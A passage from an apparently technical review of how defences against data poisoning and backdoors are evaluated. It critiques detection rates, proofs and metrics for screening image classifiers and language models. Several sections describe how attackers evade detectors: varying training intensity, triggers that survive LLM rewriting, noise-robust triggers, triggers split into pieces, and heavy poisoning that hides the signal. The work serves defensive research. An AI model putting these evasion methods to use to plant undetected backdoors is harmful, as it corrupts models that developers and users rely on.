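If 10% of ordinary texts mention a certain brand and 12% of an attacker's texts do, a filter that flags every mention has a TPR of 12% and an FPR of 10%, so it is nearly useless. But in a batch of 10,000 texts from this attacker, about 1,200 would mention the brand, compared with about 1,000 in a clean batch, with a standard deviation of 30. The attacker's batch is almost seven standard deviations above the clean average, so a defender could detect it without being able to identify its poisoned texts. The defender would need a comparable clean batch and a reason to count mentions of that brand.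 The method would fail for a batch of 100 texts, where the expected counts are 12 and 10.

For such an attack, the evaluator could count poisoned batches or suppliers instead of samples. Another option is to measure how much of the effect a defence removes:

$$\text{effect removed} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

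In the poem example, the poisoned model set 76% of its poems in the United States, and the clean model set 0.2% there. A defence that reduced the poisoned model's share to 38% would remove about half of the effect, however many poisoned poems it left. Removing half of the poisoned texts wouldn't necessarily halve the effect, because the effect may not be proportional to their number. As with pictures, the evaluator would need to repeat the runs and compare the defence with random removal.

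This measure also works for defences that flag nothing and so have no TPR. One such defence is to have a language model rewrite every training text. Wu and colleagues did this to poisoned MMLU questions with three different models. Triggers made of rare words disappeared completely, but the "(A)" labels survived in every case and the AI topic in more than 99%. Models trained on the rewritten questions still followed these two triggers at least 99.4% of the time.

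For web data, researchers may instead measure the poison's survival rate, which is the share that reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through crawling, text extraction, and filtering. If these steps count as one detector, the survival rate equals one minus the TPR. Researchers should also report the survival rate of clean text, for the same reason that they should report an FPR with a TPR.

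Zhang and colleagues provide both rates for code. A public pipeline for selecting training code accepted 93.6% of the samples from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of ordinary source files from GitHub. As a poison detector, it would have a TPR of 6.4% and an FPR of 5.0%, barely better than chance. Its designers built it to select well-formed code, and it could not check whether a program worked as intended.

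The same data show that an attacker's sample may not be harmful. The researchers found defects in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they inspected, but all of it counts as poisoned because an attacker supplied it. A detector that found only the defective samples would have a TPR of 67% and might remove all the harm, while one that found only the correct samples would remove none. Reporting a separate TPR for each group would show which samples a detector finds.

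### Judging the finished model

If no training sample stands out, a developer can examine the finished model, but detection rates for models also depend on how the evaluator builds the test. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) first tested detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme, half of them with backdoors. PICCOLO detected 81% of the compromised models and DBS detected 69%. Both try to reconstruct the trigger. Meta Classifier, which learns to distinguish clean from compromised models by statistics of their weights, such as the average and spread in each layer, also detected 69%.

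The researchers then trained new compromised models on film reviews and hate-speech data, with a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They varied how intensely each model learned the backdoor:

| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes |
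| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the weights. Departing from moderate training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech data fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO recognised almost none of the film-review models even with moderate training, so its 81% on the TrojAI models didn't carry over to another test of sentiment classifiers.

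Yan and colleagues examined the hate-speech models with a sentence trigger to find out why. After conservative training, the model's loss on the attacker's answer was about 5.0 even with the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could find the trigger and still reject it as too weak. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar wording, so a gradual search had nothing to guide it. Aggressive training also changed the weights far more than in the examples Meta Classifier was trained on.

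This attacker controls the training as well as the data, which goes beyond the usual threat model for data poisoning. The experiments also used only one network, RoBERTa-base, and no false positive rates were reported for the new models. Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on backdoors of different intensities. Testing that remedy would require holding some intensities out of the detectors' training.

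## Can a proof replace testing against a list of attacks?

A detector that catches every attack on a list may still miss one that nobody has invented yet. A proof could cover that attack too, by showing that any poisoning with a certain property must set off the detector. The choice of property matters as much as the proof, because an attacker can look for an attack that lacks it.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

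Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. One of their examples uses a model trained on unpoisoned ImageNet pictures. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else makes the model classify it as "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

In another experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the label "cat" unchanged. The trained model then tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when they contained a hat. A collection of cat photographs could easily contain hats without any attack.

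Suppose two developers have identical datasets that include cats in hats. In one case an attacker added the hats, and in the other the owners dressed up their cats. A detector that uses only the dataset must flag the same pictures in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

The tennis ball example is weaker evidence against sample-level detectors. Its dataset contains no poisoned samples, so a detector that flags nothing is correct, even though the trained model has a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

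The argument also doesn't apply to a developer who knows something beyond the dataset. Someone building a road-sign classifier knows that a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is an error. Someone with trusted photographs of cats can compare them with the collected ones. If 1 in 500 trusted photographs contains a hat but 1 in 20 collected ones does, the developer has reason to investigate. Both developers rely on an assumption, in the second case that the trusted photographs are typical. So the argument rules out a detector that works on any data against any attack, but not one that works in a setting the developer understands.

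### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues choose an assumption that they tie to the attack's own success, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a patch. Let $g(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the given label on pictures with the feature that it hasn't trained on, when its training set contains $k$ others with the feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

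$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Pictures of a rare dog breed have high strength because each one noticeably improves the model's answers on that breed, while pictures with grass in them have low strength.

To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the suspect dataset. From the results they estimated a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair of pictures, which describes how much training on picture $i$ helps the model give picture $z$ its label. For a group $G$ of $p$ pictures out of $n$, the strength of whatever feature they share is roughly

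$$s_G \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in G} w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin G} w_{z,i}\Big)$$

The value is high if training on some pictures in the group helps the model fit the others more than training on the rest of the dataset does. Pictures of patched frogs labelled "airplane" have a high value because each one strengthens the link between the patch and the label.

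Under the theorem, if the trigger is stronger by a large enough margin than every other feature that appears in the same number of pictures, the group with the highest value is exactly the set of poisoned samples. The detection rate would then be 100% and the false positive rate zero. The margin has to be larger if there are more poisoned samples or the weights predict the models' behaviour less accurately.

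This guarantee covers an exact search that is impractical to run. The search requires knowing the number of poisoned samples, and even with that number, a commercial solver needed several days for one problem. Khaddaj and colleagues instead ran a faster search that the guarantee doesn't cover. It starts with a random group of pictures and improves it by swapping pictures in and out. They tried ten group sizes with 1,000 starting points each, scored every picture by how often it ended up in a group, and discarded the top-scoring 10%.

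It still worked well in eight tests on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate ranged from 15.7% to 99.2% before the clean-up and was at most 3.6% afterwards. But the method also discarded many clean samples, while under the theorem it would discard none. With 1.5% poison, discarding 5,000 pictures means losing at least 4,250 clean ones, a false positive rate of 8.6% or more. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

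The assumption failed in one of the eight tests. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by pointing out that a successful backdoor makes the model respond to a trigger that previously had no effect, so the trigger's strength must be high at some number of poisoned samples. However, their method measures strength only when about half of the poisoned samples are present. In the failed test, the attacker had poisoned 2,500 pictures, and half of them were more than enough for the backdoor to work. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers used the true set of poisoned pictures to calculate the signal, its AUROC was only 0.61. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half raised it to 0.99, but they diagnosed the problem using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned.

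An evaluator would therefore have to fix the subset size in advance and test the detector over a wide range of poison rates. The tests would also need to include unpoisoned datasets, because every dataset has a strongest feature, and a rule that always discards 10% will discard clean pictures that have that feature. If a poisoned dataset has a natural feature stronger than the trigger, the method might remove useful examples and leave the poison.

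The same tests show that it can be possible to predict where a detector will fail from the assumption it relies on. Inverse self-paced learning, an older method, assumes that poisoned samples don't help a model classify clean ones. In six tests, it reduced the ASR to below 1% and lowered accuracy less than the new method did. In the other two, which added a trigger to correctly labelled, undistorted pictures, the ASR remained at 9.9% and 26.1%. Such pictures probably do help a model classify clean ones.

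### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, aim for a guarantee that makes no assumption about what the trigger looks like. The developer must have a dataset known to be clean and a later version that someone may have poisoned. Their test uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a list of plausible labels instead of a single answer:

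1. Train one model on the clean dataset and another on the suspect one.
2. For a new input and each possible label, use each model to score how badly the label fits.
3. Turn each score into a p-value, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels at least as badly.
4. For each model, list the labels with a p-value above a threshold $\epsilon$, such as 0.05.
5. Flag the input if the two lists have no label in common.

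For a picture of a frog with a patch, the clean model might give "frog" a p-value of 0.60 and "airplane" 0.002, while the suspect model gives them 0.003 and 0.70. At a threshold of 0.05, the clean model's list contains only "frog" and the suspect model's list contains only "airplane", so the test flags the picture.

The paper's definition of an effective attack closely matches this situation. An attack is effective for a triggered input at level $r$ if, with the clean dataset, the attacker's label has a p-value below both $r$ and the true label's p-value, and, with the poisoned dataset, only the attacker's label has a p-value above $r$. If the developer sets the threshold at $r$, the list from the poisoned dataset contains only the attacker's label and the list from the clean dataset doesn't contain it, so the test must flag the input. Detection follows almost directly from the definition,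 but it remains an open question how many successful attacks meet that definition.

Esfandiari and colleagues also give a limit of $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$ on missed detections, but their proof actually limits false alarms on ordinary inputs. Conformal prediction guarantees that a list of labels contains the true one with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, provided that the input and the reference examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the two lists are also independent, both contain the true label with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^2$. The detector flags an input when the lists have no label in common, so the chance of flagging an ordinary input is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$. Independence is doubtful when one dataset is an altered copy of the other, but without it the limit only rises to $2\epsilon$, which is an increase from 9.75% to 10%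 when $\epsilon = 0.05$.

The formula can't limit missed detections in general, because it fails when the threshold is very strict. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the supposed limit on misses also approaches zero, but the lists grow until they always overlap, so the test misses everything. The measured miss rates follow this pattern. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and poison rate | ASR | Missed at ε = 0.1 | Missed at ε = 0.05 | Missed at ε = 0.01 |
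|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from the formula | | 19.0 | 9.75 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01% | 97.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GTSRB, 0.01% | 87.8 | 27.1 | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| GTSRB, 0.1% | 99.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| GTSRB, 1% | 99.98 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.3 |

Esfandiari and colleagues state that the miss rates for effective attacks are below the limit. This is true of most results at the two looser thresholds, but at 0.01 the test missed about 14% of triggered road signs at the two higher poison rates, which is seven times the limit. The attack worked almost every time. The model gave the attacker's answer on these signs, but another label probably stayed plausible enough for the lists to overlap, which puts the signs outside the formal definition. An evaluator should therefore report what share of successfully attacked inputs meets the definition at the chosen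 threshold.

The test raised few false alarms, wrongly flagging at most 1.6% of clean inputs in the patch tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. It also detected the triggerless attack from *Witches' Brew*, with a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.15.

The researchers measured these rates on 500 triggered and 500 clean pictures that neither model had trained on. Confusion Training screens a training set, so their comparison with its rates mixes two different tasks. In the patch tests, the suspect dataset was the clean dataset with a patch added to some pictures. A real update might also include pictures from a new camera or new kinds of road sign, and the two models could then disagree for harmless reasons. An evaluator needs to run the test on real updates that contain no poison to find out how many clean samples a developer would lose.

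### A certificate that depends on the trigger's size

RPP, the detector from Lin and colleagues that did well on datasets with unequal classes, comes with two guarantees, one for poisoned samples and one for clean ones. Its score is the average effect of random noise $\eta$ on the model's predicted probabilities:

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[\max_k\,\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\eta)\big|\Big]$$

RPP flags a sample if its score is at or below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold by scoring a set of trusted clean samples (100 in the main tests) and choosing the value that about 5% of them fall below.

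The certificate for poisoned samples concerns the size of the trigger $\delta$, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the picture. It promises detection if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The model gives the attacker's label to the triggered picture with probability $p$, and to a noisy copy without the trigger with probability at most $\bar p_t$. The quantity $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the triggered picture's score.

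Lin and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ with the detection threshold. They report thresholds of around 0.5 for classes of equal size and 0.001 when the largest class is 200 times the size of the smallest. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.99$ and $\bar p_t = 0.2$, the trigger's size would have to be at least 0.82 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Neither is large, since a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black background has a size of 5.2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

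The certificate has a gap, though, because the proof relies on a minimum for the triggered picture's score. A larger trigger lowers that minimum, which allows a score below the threshold but doesn't guarantee one. If a model responded to a patch only when every pixel was exactly right, any noise would break the trigger, the score would be high, and RPP would keep the sample however large the patch was. To rule out such a model, the developer needs to know that the score stays below the threshold, but using the threshold in place of $\zeta$ assumes this without proving it.

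One of Lin and colleagues' own adaptive attacks teaches a model to ignore the trigger when it is noisy. The attacker gives four fifths of the chosen pictures the trigger and the target label, then adds a noisy version of the trigger to the rest and leaves their labels alone. On CIFAR-10, RPP caught 90.0% of the poison when the classes were equal in size and 59.7% when the imbalance was 200 to 1.

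The certificate also covers only attacks with one trigger and one target class. It holds only if the attacker can't control the training or poison the trusted samples, and if the model that computes the scores has learned the backdoor.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues used a fixed trigger size of 0.8 as the boundary instead of calculating it for each sample. Above it, RPP caught between 84.5% and 100% of the poison from BadNets across four image collections. Below it, attacks at low poison rates mostly failed, with an ASR of around 20%, but an attacker could restore the ASR to above 90% by poisoning 10% of the data. With triggers still below the boundary, RPP then caught 99.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% when the imbalance was 200 to 1. Detection below the boundary can therefore range from nearly perfect to poor, so an evaluator has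 to measure it.

The guarantee for clean samples limits the false positive rate to

$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate and $n$ the number of trusted samples. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the limit is 6.0%. In the tests with those settings, the measured rate reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was never below 11.6%.

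Chance explains only a small part of this. The limit applies on average over many possible sets of trusted samples, and with a single set of 100, the true rate would usually be between about 2% and 11%. A rate of 30% means that the clean samples under inspection don't behave like the trusted ones, although the theorem requires them to. A likely reason is that the model has trained on the inspected samples but not on the trusted ones. Models tend to make more confident predictions on pictures they have trained on, so noise changes those predictions less, and RPP treats this stability as a sign of poison. An evaluator can check this by comparing the scores of trusted samples with those of clean training samples. At a rate of 30%, a developer screening CIFAR-10 would lose about 15,000 clean pictures.

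### Can an attack be both robust and hard to detect?

These guarantees share the idea that an attack strong enough to work must also leave a signal. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested a version of this idea experimentally in *Pick your Poison*. They define an attack's robustness as the ASR that remains after the developer repairs the model in a way that loses at most two points of clean accuracy. They define detectability as the AUROC for telling poisoned models from clean ones, so it measures only model-level detection.

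The detector first repairs a copy of the suspect model using a small set of trusted pictures. It then searches for a trigger that fools the original model but not the repaired one. This avoids a weakness of Neural Cleanse, which often finds patterns that would fool any model, such as a pattern that resembles an airplane.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, five poisoned pictures gave an ASR of 69% and a detectability of 0.56. With 20, the ASR was 99% and the detectability 0.80. More poison also made the backdoor harder to remove. Repairing a model trained with 10 poisoned pictures lowered its accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for 2,000. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive a repair therefore has a reason to use more poison, but this makes the model easier to recognise as compromised.

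Lukas and Kerschbaum tested six published attacks and found none that was both robust and hard to detect. They also designed an attack that splits the trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece on each poisoned picture, and uses several pieces at once against the finished model. This attack kept an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 35% after repair, but the detector identified it easily. An attacker who controlled the training achieved an ASR of at least 75% after repair, with a detectability of no more than 0.66. The trade-off between robustness and detectability therefore seems to depend on the attacker having access only to the data.

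They call the trade-off fundamental but have not proved it. They mainly varied the number of poisoned pictures, and acknowledge that they learned little about the effect of a trigger's size, position or complexity. Their results also depend on their own repair method and detector. On ImageNet, one attack with distorted pictures had an ASR of 46% and a detectability of only 0.55. It counts as weak because repair removed most of its effect, but a developer who repairs only models that a detector has flagged would probably have left the attack in place.

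The trade-off may not hold for detectors that screen training data. More poison usually makes their task easier, but it hid the signal in the failed test by Khaddaj and colleagues. In Tamang's tests, Activation Clustering stopped flagging anything once poison made up half of a class. An evaluator would have to measure the detection rate, the false positive rate and the ASR after cleaning at each poison rate. The model-level version still lacks a figure for how many clean models the detector would reject at a threshold fixed in advance.
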